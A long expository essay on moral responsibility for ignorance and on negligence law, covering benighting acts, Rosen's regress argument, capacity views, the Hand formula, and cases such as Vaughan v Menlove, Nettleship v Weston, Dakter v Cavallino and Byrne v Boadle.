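In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier failure in such cases a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission by which someone causes their own later ignorance or fails to cure it. Her examples include a doctor who gives a treatment that turns out to be harmful. Suppose the doctor has let her medical journals pile up unread, and one contains a report that a treatment she often uses is dangerous for patients with a certain condition. A month later she gives it to such a patient, who is badly hurt. She meant to help and did not know of the danger, but her ignorance resulted from a benighting act, leaving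 the journal unread.

In a variant of the example, a nurse accidentally throws the journal away before the doctor sees it. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, uses this variant to show that a doctor may be blameless for not knowing something she ought to have known.

Benighting acts also raise a puzzle about luck. Imagine a second doctor who leaves the same journal unread but happens never to meet a patient with the condition. The two doctors were equally lazy. If all the first doctor's blame comes from her laziness, it is hard to see why she should be more to blame than the second, although people would certainly treat her as if she were. Most philosophers who trace blame backwards also assume that the doctor is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not knowing. Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, argues that blame for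 an ignorant wrong can sometimes be traced to a benighting act without depending on blame for the ignorance.

### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2004) asked what made the benighting act itself blameworthy, and their arguments leave very little that people can be blamed for. Neither denied that people do wrong. The sceptic in Rosen's notes *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) already accepts that much of what people do is wrong, and doubts only that they are responsible for it.

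FitzPatrick lays out Rosen's version in ten steps, of which these are the core:

1. People are to blame for a wrong act either directly, or because they are to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. They are directly to blame only if they knew, as they acted, that they had most reason not to do it.
3. So people who do wrong in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
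4. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for some earlier failure that caused it, such as not asking or not checking.
5. That failure was itself either knowing or ignorant. If it was ignorant, steps 3 and 4 apply to it in turn.
6. So blame for an ignorant act must trace back to some moment when the person knowingly did wrong.

Step 4 assumes that nobody can simply choose what to believe. A belief, in Rosen's words, "simply happens in me or to me", so people can control their beliefs only through what they do, such as whom they ask and what they read. Philosophers call the knowing wrong in step 6 clear-eyed akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement with that judgement fully in mind.

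Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient whose blood is type B. She believes the blood is right, so she is not directly to blame for the transfusion. She believes it because she did not double-check the chart. Checking it never crossed her mind, so at that moment she did not know what she should have been doing. Perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she is often forgetful, and knew that she ought to arrange reminders but didn't bother, her mistake traces back to a knowing wrong and she is to blame. If she had never forgotten before, there is no knowing wrong to trace it to, and on Rosen's view she is blameless.

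According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that ignorance can seldom be traced back to a knowing wrong, because people rarely think of a precaution, judge that they ought to take it, and decide not to. Rosen instead thinks that people can hardly ever tell clear-eyed akrasia from ordinary weakness, in which someone temporarily persuades himself that the tempting option is fine.

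Rosen's claim is the easier to resist. FitzPatrick observes that people often know they shouldn't be eating a third bowl of ice cream and feel ashamed while eating it, which would be strange if they had persuaded themselves that it was all right. They sometimes admit afterwards that they knew. Hiding what they were doing is also some evidence that they knew, but it isn't conclusive. Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data, told a court that doing so had come to seem right because the people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. If that was true, he may have hidden the falsification only because he expected others to disagree.

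This leaves Zimmerman's and Levy's claim that knowing wrongs are rare, and with it the question whether blame really needs one.

### Suspecting without knowing

One weakness in the argument is that people are often only partly aware. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, compares two women who spoon cyanide into someone's coffee. Anne believes, through no fault of her own, that it is sugar. Alice thinks it is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. Neither knows that it is poison, but it would be absurd to excuse Alice, and we can blame her without finding out how she came to be unsure. Harman infers that lack of knowledge alone is not an excuse, and that if anything excuses Anne, it is her false belief. Rosen later conceded the point about cases like Alice's.

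Much everyday carelessness lies somewhere between Anne and Alice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Philip Robichaud's example of a driver who thinks it would be good to check his brake lights before each journey, but doesn't think he has a duty to. He doesn't check, the lights fail, and someone dies. Robichaud holds that the driver can be directly to blame, because he was aware of a reason good enough to make checking the rational thing to do. Levy objects that when someone has adequate reasons both to act and not to act, trivial influences settle what he does, so others can't reasonably expect the driver to check. That seems too generous to the driver, because people constantly expect each other to act on reasons that aren't decisive, such as a faint smell of gas.

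Learning about a field tends to move a person from Anne's position to Alice's, because much of what experts learn is where they might be wrong. A guest who finds an unlabelled jar of white crystals in a kitchen assumes it is sugar. A chemist who finds the same jar on a laboratory bench can't innocently assume that, because she knows that many white crystals are poisonous.

### What a person could and should have known

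Other critics deny that blame has to trace back to a knowing wrong, or even a half-knowing one. FitzPatrick uses a case from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Mr Potter, a powerful businessman, closes down the institution that lends to the poor families of his town. He thinks this is aggressive but permissible business, when it is really ruthless. His father taught him to think this way, and he has dismissed every opposing view since. If he never saw that he was reasoning badly, Rosen's argument implies that he is blameless.

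FitzPatrick thinks the right question is what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter is intelligent and well educated, and has lived for years in the same town as people who think differently, but he dismissed them out of arrogance and complacency. On FitzPatrick's account, ignorance is culpable if the person, given their capabilities and opportunities, could reasonably have been expected to take steps that would have avoided or cured it. They must also have failed to take those steps through akrasia or the culpable exercise of a vice, such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity.

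Potter's business skill counts against him on this account. He would never judge the stock market by listening only to one firm with a stake in the answer, so he knows how to test an opinion, but he fails to apply the method to his morals. FitzPatrick accepts that if Potter had not even understood that people should examine their beliefs, we would have to look further back to find out why. Knowing more does weaken the excuse in this case, because Potter already had the particular skill that would have corrected his ignorance.

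Harman thinks Rosen would not change his mind, since an arrogant man believes the views he dismisses are not worth his time, and that belief is itself ignorance. She also finds FitzPatrick too optimistic about moral learning, because many businesspeople have heard the arguments on all sides, thought hard about them and still reached the wrong answer.

Philosophers known as capacitarians don't require a vice either. They hold that a person can be directly to blame for an act done in ignorance if they could and should have been aware of the relevant fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with a pilot who starts to take off without noticing that the gust lock, which holds the plane's controls still on the ground, is engaged. In Fernando Rudy-Hiller's version (2017), the pilot is to blame only if he had the capacity to notice the lock, had a fair opportunity to use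 that capacity, and ought to have noticed. If he has noticed the lock on similar occasions before, he has the capacity. A sudden heart attack would take away his opportunity. George Sher (2009) instead judges capacity by whether the pilot would have noticed in a range of similar circumstances.

The view fits many ordinary judgements. Suppose Frank burns down a house because he forgot to turn off the stove. He has never forgotten before, and has never had reason to worry that he might. There was no earlier failure, but his landlord will still blame him, and most people would think the landlord is entitled to.

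Critics reply that the landlord may be confusing causing a wrong with deserving blame for it. Sher thinks Frank is to blame if the wrong originated in him, whether or not he had control over it or bore anyone ill will. Angela Smith objects that this threatens to turn blame into a statement about causes, as when people "blame" a short circuit for a fire. Levy objects that blaming Frank is unfair, because he could not have decided to remember the stove unless he was already thinking of it. Levy argues that expecting him to remember means expecting him to do the right thing "by chance or by some kind of glitch".

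Rudy-Hiller came to agree with part of this. In 2019 he added that people are to blame for a lapse only if they were aware of the risk that their attention would fail and knew how to prevent it. Otherwise they are entitled to rely on their minds to work as usual. Suppose Frank has to change his menu at the last moment for guests who can't eat gluten, and is then so busy entertaining them that he forgets the stove. He has never been in this position before and has no particular warning that he might forget, so on the revised view he is blameless. The change makes the view fairer, but it gives up the judgement that Frank is to blame, which is what made the view attractive.

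### Does moral ignorance excuse?

The regress argument applies equally to moral and factual ignorance. If a surgeon is blameless because she blamelessly believed the blood was the right type, then an ancient slaveholder who blamelessly believed slavery was permissible must be blameless too. Rosen stresses that nobody around such a man was arguing against slavery. The man had thought about morality as much as anyone else and had not neglected any evidence.

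Harman rejects the inference that moral ignorance excuses because factual ignorance does. Anne is innocent because nothing in her mind could justify blaming her. She does not know that she is poisoning anyone, or even that she might be. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people but does not believe that this is wrong, and Harman holds that he can be to blame without that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between awareness that an act is wrong and awareness of the features that make it wrong.

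Harman proposes that people have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and that they can break this duty even if they have reasoned carefully. Following Nomy Arpaly, she suggests that a false moral belief and the act it leads to may both be blameworthy because they show that the person cares too little about what matters morally. She applies this to a 1950s father who saves for his sons' education but not his daughter's, and to a man who grows up in a Mafia family and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay. Harman accepts that these men may have been unlucky in their upbringing, but says that their bad luck was to become, in some respects, bad people.

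Her diagnosis of the coffee case is convincing. Anne's innocence shows that people need some awareness of what they are doing to be blameworthy, but not that they also need the right moral theory. It is less clear that the slaveholder deserves *full* blame. FitzPatrick's question about reasonable expectations still applies to him, and it may be that hardly anyone in his place would have seen that slavery was wrong. A middle position is that moral ignorance reduces blame when it was very hard to escape, but seldom removes it.

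On Harman's view, technical learning only sometimes affects whether someone is excused. It makes no difference if their ignorance is purely moral, but it often reveals the features that make an act wrong. Levy gives an example in which plants can suffer. Matthew Talbert holds that someone who walks on them with no idea of this is innocent, but that a botanist who has discovered it and walks on them anyway is not, even if she thinks their suffering doesn't matter.

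### The expert who does not think of it

In a case of Zimmerman's, Perry comes across a crash in which a woman, Doris, is stuck in a burning car. Fearing an explosion, he quickly drags her out, which paralyses her. We can compare a layman with an expert by imagining two versions of Perry. One is a passer-by who has never heard that moving an injured person can damage the spine. The other is an off-duty paramedic who teaches this to trainees but does not think of it in the rush.

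On the capacity view the passer-by has a good excuse, since he couldn't call to mind something that he had never learned and had no duty to learn. The paramedic had the knowledge and has used it many times. If he also had a fair opportunity to think of it, he is to blame and the passer-by is not. To this extent knowing more does take the excuse away. Training may even affect the opportunity, because a fire that would drive everything from a layman's mind is the kind of scene in which paramedics learn to think. (Negligence law has its own rules about special knowledge.)

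Aquinas's question about what knowledge would have changed still matters here. If the car really was about to explode, the paramedic might have dragged Doris out the same way even if he had remembered everything about spines. In that case his lapse made no difference to what happened, and he did nothing wrong that needs an excuse.

Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge that a person isn't thinking of counts as knowledge for the purpose of blame. Ishtiyaque Haji thinks it does. His character Tara drinks a third gin and tonic without thinking that it's wrong, but in the ordinary sense she knows she shouldn't. Levy replies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people can deliberately guide their behaviour only by reasons they are aware of at the time. If Levy is right, the paramedic's years of training have no bearing on whether he is to blame for those few seconds,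 except as grounds for asking whether he should have prepared better.

The main views disagree most sharply about routine lapses. Harman describes a doctor who forgets to check a chart, misses an allergy and prescribes an antibiotic that kills the patient. If the doctor has no history of forgetting, took reasonable precautions and was not distracted, the views reach different conclusions about whether ignorance excuses the doctor.

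| View | What blame for the lapse requires | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman and Rosen | A knowing wrong, now or earlier | Excused |
| FitzPatrick | A reasonable step that she failed to take through akrasia or vice | Probably excused |
| Rudy-Hiller in 2017 | She could and should have thought of it, and had a fair opportunity | To blame |
| Rudy-Hiller in 2019 | As in 2017, plus awareness of the risk of forgetting and of how to prevent it | Excused unless something warned her |
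| Sher | She would have thought of it in similar circumstances, and fell below the standard | To blame |
| Harman | Knowledge that grounds blame, here that doctors ought to check | To blame |

Harman's account most directly counts the doctor's knowledge against her. She knows that she is prescribing a drug, that she has not looked at the chart, and that she should look at it in such cases. An untrained volunteer who handed over the same pills might know none of this.

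But judging blame by the capacity to remember gives odd results. Suppose one doctor forgets the chart once in 2,000 prescriptions and another once in 20. If each writes 4,000 prescriptions a year, the first will forget about twice and the second about 200 times. The first doctor plainly has the capacity to remember, so on the capacity view each of her two lapses looks blameworthy. The second doctor's capacity is more doubtful, so if only capacity counted, his bad memory would give him the better excuse. Hardly anyone would accept that. The usual answer is that he is to blame for not arranging for someone to check, since he knew he was forgetful. That failure is a benighting omission, and blaming him for it doesn't depend on his having a superior ability to remember.

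The capacity view can avoid the odd result only by relying on its other condition, that the person *should* have been aware. That condition needs a standard, and one that people can reliably meet could require a doctor to use a checklist or a pharmacist to check her prescriptions, but it could not require her never to forget. Greater knowledge matters here because an experienced doctor knows how easily busy people overlook an allergy and how to guard against it. She therefore meets even the conditions Rudy-Hiller added in 2019. If she works without a checklist out of pride in her memory, she has little excuse when she forgets.

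Suppose instead that the doctor goes through the checklist properly but still misses a line. Harman would blame her, because on Harman's view people can be to blame for forgetting even after taking every reasonable precaution. That is hard to accept, because the doctor would be to blame for a lapse she had done all she reasonably could to prevent, while a newcomer who had never heard of the allergy, and had no duty to know of it, would escape blame only because they knew less.

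## What does negligence law expect of people with less or more skill than average?

Philosophers disagree about whether to blame a doctor who works carefully through a checklist and still misses an allergy. A court hearing a negligence claim against her decides a narrower question, whether she took the care that a reasonable doctor would have taken. When judges compare people with this imaginary person, they make almost no allowance for someone clumsier or slower than average, but they require someone who knows more than average to use that knowledge.

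### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Under the third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, people are negligent if they do not take reasonable care under all the circumstances. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) The main things to weigh, according to the provision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, are how likely harm is, how bad it could be, and how burdensome it would be to prevent.

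Judge Learned Hand had already expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and she sank. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose, and Hand had to decide whether his absence made the owner negligent. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

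Suppose keeping a bargee on board costs $40 a day and would prevent any sinking, which would cost $50,000. In a crowded harbour, the chance of a sinking might be 1 in 500 a day. P times L is $100, more than the $40 for the bargee, so leaving the barge empty is negligent. In a quiet harbour, the chance might be 1 in 5,000. P times L is only $10, so the owner can reasonably let the bargee go home, and is not negligent even if the barge sinks that night. Hand held that the owner of the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was busy with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry.

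Juries rarely have such figures. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), a hotel guest sued after an intruder attacked her in her room, and the jury found for the hotel. Judge Richard Posner, who let the verdict stand, noted that she had made little effort to show what better precautions would have cost or whether they would have worked. The intruder had come in through an unlocked door, so a better lock would not have stopped him. Posner thought juries would keep making rough judgements of reasonableness for many years.

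The formula helps to show why skill matters. An expert may know that a danger is more likely than it looks, which raises the P she must account for. She may also be able to prevent it more easily, which lowers B. But skill can also allow her to do more, because it makes some activities safer. An experienced surgeon can reasonably attempt an operation that a trainee should leave to someone else.

### Doing one's best is not enough

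The leading case on people of low ability is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and people warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

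Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and that the jury had rightly compared Menlove with a man of ordinary prudence.

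Menlove may not have been stupid. One of the judges suspected that he had been thinking of his insurance, and he sounds more reckless than stupid, since he heard five weeks of warnings and decided to take the chance. But Tindal's rule also covers people who cannot judge such a risk.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defended this rule in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that a man born hasty and awkward may get some allowance in "the courts of Heaven", but his accidents trouble his neighbours just as much as if he had been careless. Holmes also thought it impossible to measure other people's powers precisely. He accepted exceptions for young children and for obvious defects such as blindness. A blind man need not take precautions that require sight, but he must allow for his blindness when deciding what to do.

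Learners get no such exception. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), a learner driver mounted the pavement and hit a lamp-post, injuring the friend who was teaching her. Lord Denning held her to the same standard as any other driver because this "eliminates the personal equation" (quoted in PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*). Lord Justice Salmon agreed that a learner owes people on or near the road the skill of a reasonably competent and experienced driver. PolyU's teaching notes apply the same reasoning to student health workers, who must have at least the competence needed to treat patients safely.

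This standard is harder to justify when the injured person is the instructor, who knows how inexperienced the driver is. The High Court of Australia once held an unskilled driver to a lower standard of care towards a passenger who had volunteered to supervise, but it abandoned that exception in *Imbree v. McNeilly* (2008).

English judges still apply *Nettleship*, and not only to driving. Solicitors Journal's *Haines v Talbott* describes a 2026 case in which Zoe Haines, aged 20, put far too much oil in her car's engine. The car lost power and filled the road with smoke, and a van hit her as she was getting away from it. The judge found the van driver negligent, but expected no less of Haines in maintaining her car despite her youth and inexperience, and she bore 30 percent of the responsibility.

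### Those who know more must use it

Courts treat unusually high ability differently. Under the superior-knowledge rule in section 12 of the third Restatement, having more skill or knowledge than most people is one of the circumstances to consider in judging whether someone behaved as a reasonably careful person would. Tindal's judgment in *Vaughan v. Menlove* contains an illustration, though he used it to make another point. A chemist leaves together ingredients that are harmless separately but can ignite when combined, and they burn a neighbour's property. Tindal had no doubt that the neighbour could sue. A lodger who knew no chemistry and put the same ingredients together while tidying might well have taken reasonable care.

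The English case on this point is *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). For years Stokes's work soaked his clothes in mineral oil, and he died of cancer of the scrotum. His employers knew that the oil carried this risk, but they neither warned their workers nor arranged regular medical examinations. According to XpertHR's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd*, an employer can normally follow recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but has to keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge. One that knows more than average about a risk may also have to take more than average precautions. St John's Chambers (2018), a group of barristers writing about a later asbestos case, still treat *Stokes* as the basis of the test for employers' negligence. (Courts similarly hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products.)

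In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing*, workers claimed that noise in the factories of four clothing employers had damaged their hearing. According to the judgment published by The National Archives (2011), the Court of Appeal held employers with average knowledge liable from January 1988, but held three of the four companies liable from late 1983 because they knew more than average. Those dates no longer stand, because the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's more lenient decision by three votes to two, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

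A gap of four years seems hard on the better-informed companies. An employer that pays for research into noise becomes liable earlier than a competitor that never looked into it, which could discourage such research. The duty to keep up with developing knowledge partly answers this objection, since an employer cannot avoid liability by ignoring what the rest of its industry knows, but it gives nobody a reason to learn more than that. Still, ignoring extra knowledge looks worse, because a company that had discovered a deadly risk could then carry on as before until its competitors discovered it too.

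Both halves of the asymmetry are therefore meant to protect other people, who can rely on everyone around them to meet a minimum standard and on anyone who sees an unusual danger not to ignore it.

### A truck driver on a wet road

Judges usually deny that experts owe other people a higher duty of care, although the superior-knowledge rule seems to imply it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015) contains an unusually full argument on this question.

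On 29 May 2008, Ronald Dakter stopped his car at a junction in Elroy, Wisconsin, to turn left. As he turned, his car and an oncoming 65-foot semi-trailer truck collided, and he was seriously injured. The truck's driver, Dale Cavallino, had driven such trucks for 31 years. At trial, a retired truck-driving instructor told the jury that a truck takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty, as Cavallino's was, and that drivers should cut their speed by a third on a wet road, which Cavallino had not done. An expert for the defence replied that driving so slowly can be dangerous because other drivers don't expect it.

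The trial judge told the jury that Cavallino had to use the care, skill and judgement of a reasonable semi-truck driver, taking into account what commercial licence holders know. The jury attributed 65 percent of the negligence to Cavallino and 35 percent to Dakter, and assessed Dakter's damages at about $1.1 million. Cavallino appealed. Both sides agreed that all drivers owe each other ordinary care, but he argued that the judge had in effect held him to a higher standard.

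Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote the majority opinion, disagreed, reasoning that ordinary care is what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, and that Cavallino's training was one of the circumstances. She also relied on the rule that people practising a trade or profession must show the skill of a reasonable member of it. Cavallino argued that this rule covered only professions such as medicine, but Abrahamson pointed out that it also covers plumbers, carpenters and blacksmiths. Following a textbook by Dan Dobbs and others, she held that a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses whatever special knowledge he has, but may not tell them that he owes a higher standard of care. The judge in this case had also reminded the jury several times that everyone owed ordinary care.

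The Hand formula clarifies her distinction, because special knowledge changes the numbers that go into it. If Cavallino knew that his empty trailer would take longer to stop on a wet road, he had to account for a higher chance of a collision than a driver who didn't know this. A higher *standard* would change the formula itself. For example, he might have to spend $150 to prevent an expected loss of $100, which no reasonable person would do. The majority required Cavallino to use ordinary caution, but with a trained driver's understanding of the danger.

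Chief Justice Patience Roggensack thought the instruction was wrong because it told the jury that Cavallino had to act like a reasonable truck driver, which allowed them to judge him by a different standard from Dakter's. In her view, special skills matter in fields where only people with those skills work, such as medicine or law, but professionals and amateurs share public roads and should all owe the same ordinary care. She still voted to uphold the verdict, since other parts of the judge's instructions were correct and the evidence against Cavallino was strong.

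Her objection is fair if the issue is whether truck drivers should be more cautious than everyone else. But ordinary care depends on the circumstances, and Cavallino's truck was one of them. Anyone who drives a 65-foot vehicle on a public road ought to know how long it takes to stop, whether or not they have a commercial licence. The instruction may therefore have required little more of Cavallino than ordinary care would have required of anyone driving that truck.

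Ian Hackett, a lawyer writing for defence attorneys, also doubts that the duty stayed the same. In *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, Hackett points out that the majority cut short a quotation from *Osborne v. Montgomery*, the 1931 case on which it relied. The judges in *Osborne* had drafted a model instruction on negligence, and wrote that someone with superior knowledge must use that knowledge, "so the instruction would not be applicable to such a case". Hackett takes this to mean that such people owe more than ordinary care. But the passage can also be read as leaving the duty unchanged, because the model instruction mentioned only the knowledge that an ordinary person has and would have needed rewording for an expert anyway.

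The wording of jury instructions can still affect a verdict. In *Wood v. Groh* (2000), which Open Casebook also reprints, a teenager broke into his father's locked gun cabinet with a screwdriver, took a handgun and accidentally shot a girl at a party. The trial judge told the jury that the boy's parents owed reasonable care in storing the gun. The Kansas Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge should have said "the highest degree of care", even though it accepted that reasonable care meant the same thing for something as dangerous as a gun. If jurors understand the two phrases differently, Cavallino had some reason to worry about how they would understand "a reasonable semi truck driver".

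### Ordinary competence in a profession

Professionals must meet a much higher standard than a passer-by, but the law requires ordinary competence, not excellence. The English test comes from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Bolam's doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and he suffered fractures. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use the drug. The case summary *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care* records that the judge told the jury to compare the doctor with "the ordinary skilled man" in his profession. A doctor who followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion was not negligent just because other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added that judges can reject a professional practice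 that doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

Ordinary competence is close to the level a surgeon needs to practise properly. It can't mean average performance, because about half of all surgeons would then fall short. The standard also allows for some bad results. Competent valuers, for example, can put quite different prices on the same building, so judges allow them a margin of error.

Judges also accept that a competent professional can make a wrong decision, so a bad result does not prove negligence. In *Whitehouse v. Jordan* (1980), a baby suffered brain damage after an obstetrician tried to deliver him with forceps. The claim was that the obstetrician had pulled too long and too hard. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had said that a doctor's error of judgement is not negligence. The House of Lords also found for the obstetrician, but corrected Denning by saying that an error of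 judgement is negligent if a reasonably competent doctor taking ordinary care would not have made it. Calling a mistake an error of judgement is therefore not enough to excuse it.

In *Wimpey Construction UK Ltd v D V Poole* (1984), the judge held that professionals who offer more than ordinary skill still have to meet only the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner. But he also held that a professional who actually knows of a danger can't defend himself by showing that an ordinary colleague would not have known. For example, an engineer who knows that a certain kind of soil is unstable has to act on that knowledge, even if most engineers don't have it. *Skill and care in building*, a guide for the construction industry, draws the same point about knowledge from the case.

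American law requires rather more, because the Restatement takes into account superior skill as well as superior knowledge. But people only have to use their extra skill in a way that is reasonable in the circumstances. This limit matters because people can't use a skill as reliably as a fact they know. An engineer who knows about the soil can write a warning on every plan, but Austin's golfer can't hole every short putt. If courts judged a gifted surgeon by her best operation, they would find her negligent on most working days.

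### Hart's two questions

In "Negligence, *Mens Rea* and Criminal Responsibility" (1961), H. L. A. Hart asked first whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and second whether the accused, with his own mental and physical capacities, could have taken them. Hart argued that punishment for carelessness can be just, provided the person had the capacity and a fair chance to take care. He was responding to lawyers who thought it unjust to punish anyone who had not been aware of the risk. Rudy-Hiller's capacity view of ignorance sets conditions similar to Hart's.

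Civil courts generally ask only what a reasonable person would have done, so they can find people at fault who could not have done any better, as Hart recognised. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, may have concentrated as hard as she could and used all the skill a beginner has. Denning accepted that a learner in her position was not morally at fault, but she was still liable because she had failed to drive like a competent driver. He thought the risk should fall on her because she had insurance.

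This is easier to accept once we separate compensation from punishment. When a learner hits a pedestrian, somebody has to bear the cost. We can make the learner or her insurer pay without thinking badly of her, as long as we think the person who created the danger should bear the loss before the person she hit. It would be much harder to justify sending her to prison for something she could not have avoided, which is why Hart cared whether the accused could have taken the precautions. Although she could have chosen not to drive, it would be odd to blame her for taking lessons, since every competent driver was once a learner.

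The superior-knowledge rule takes a person's own abilities into account, but only to their disadvantage. The argument that excuses weaken as ability grows has limited force in civil negligence, because an adult of low ability has little excuse to begin with. Greater ability instead changes what counts as reasonable care, and a capable defendant who took that care is not at fault, even if she could easily have avoided the harm.

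### The waiter who recognises the poison

Two other judges in *Dakter* thought it essential that Cavallino was using his special knowledge in the job for which he had learned it. Justice Annette Ziegler, joined by Justice Michael Gableman, agreed with the instruction because Cavallino was driving a truck at the time. She wrote that it would have been wrong to judge him as a professional truck driver if he had been driving an ordinary car. Her opinion raises the question of whether people must use what they know when it has nothing to do with their current role.

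The German criminal-law theorist Günther Jakobs gives a starker example. A biology student working as a waiter is about to serve an exotic salad when he notices a fruit in it that he knows from his studies to be poisonous. He serves the salad anyway. An ordinary waiter would not have recognised the fruit and would have done nothing wrong by serving it.

Jakobs concludes that the student is not criminally responsible for poisoning the guest. In his theory, people in a complex society deal with each other mostly as holders of roles, and each role carries a limited set of expectations. Guests expect a waiter to bring the food and be reasonably clean, but not to know botany, and the kitchen is responsible for what is in the salad. Jakobs also finds it strange to impose a duty to use knowledge that the student had no duty to acquire or remember. He thinks the student is at most guilty of failing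 to help someone in danger, a much less serious offence in German law that anyone can commit, whatever their role.

Limiting duties in this way has some merit. Without such limits, well-educated people would have to use all their knowledge in every job, and an off-duty structural engineer would have to assess a café's ceiling before sitting down. Roles also make it clear whom to rely on. If a restaurant divides up the work sensibly, its guests are safer when the cook checks the ingredients than when everyone half-expects a waiter to do it.

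But Jakobs's conclusion is hard to believe, and most German criminal lawyers reject it. Claus Roxin, for example, decides whether an act creates a forbidden risk by taking the standpoint of a careful observer who also has any special knowledge the actor has. Such an observer would see that serving this plate could kill the guest. The student also hands over the poison himself, rather than merely failing to help. Everyone has a duty not to do that, and his job as a waiter does not release him from it.

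The Hand formula gives the same answer, because taking the plate back to the kitchen takes the student only a minute, while the probability of harm is high and the loss would be a human life. Under section 12 of the Restatement, his knowledge is one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether he acted with reasonable care. Even Ziegler's opinion doesn't support serving the salad. A truck driver in his own car may not have to drive like a professional, but if he knows from experience that the truck ahead is about to shed its load, he can't reasonably ignore it.

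Jakobs's argument works better against a duty to go looking for danger, because the student's role does limit what he has to find out. He need not inspect each salad as a botanist would, and if he carries out a plate without looking at it, he has done only what another waiter would do. Once he has recognised the fruit, there is nothing left to find out. If he only half-recognises it, he is in much the same position as Harman's Alice, who was unsure whether she was serving cyanide. He doesn't need to be certain, or to identify the species, before he asks the cook.

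## When is a failure itself evidence of fault?

A court can compare a defendant with a reasonable person only if it knows what the defendant did, and often nobody can say. A plane vanishes over the sea, or a patient wakes from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the people who might explain it are dead, were unconscious, or have reasons to keep quiet. In some of these cases, judges let the accident itself count as evidence that someone was careless. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It is usually the closest negligence law comes to presuming fault, and the reasoning behind it helps show when a skilled defendant's failure should arouse suspicion.

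### The falling barrel

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upstairs window of a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool and knocked down a man walking past. The man, Byrne, couldn't say why it fell or what the dealer, Boadle, had done wrong. Chief Baron Pollock held that he didn't have to, because sometimes "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence".

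Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, quote the conditions that another English court set out two years later. The defendant or his employees must have been managing the thing that caused the harm, and the accident must be one that doesn't ordinarily happen if the people in charge take proper care. The defendant can still avoid liability by explaining what happened. American courts changed the first condition to "exclusive control" and added that the victim must not have contributed to the injury.

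The requirement of exclusive control caused trouble because the person in control is sometimes the wrong person to suspect. If a car's axle suddenly snaps, the driver was in control, but whoever supplied the car is more likely to be at fault. The third Restatement of Torts drops the requirement. The test is now whether the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because of negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. Twerski, who had strongly criticized the old requirement in earlier work with a co-author, welcomes the change in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*.

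Whether a court will infer negligence from an injury depends heavily on the type of accident, as two Californian cases show. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with pain near his shoulder that later developed into paralysis. He sued everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, and the court allowed an inference of negligence. In *Farber v. Olkon* (1953), the same court refused to allow that inference for a patient whose bones had broken during electroshock therapy. He too had been unconscious and unable to explain his injury, but such fractures often happened even when the staff took care.

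In the great majority of American states, according to Kahn and Lopatka, the doctrine allows jurors to infer negligence but does not require them to. Under California's standard instruction, jurors may find for the claimant only if negligence is more probable than not, given all the evidence. A few states go further and presume negligence until the defendant rebuts it.

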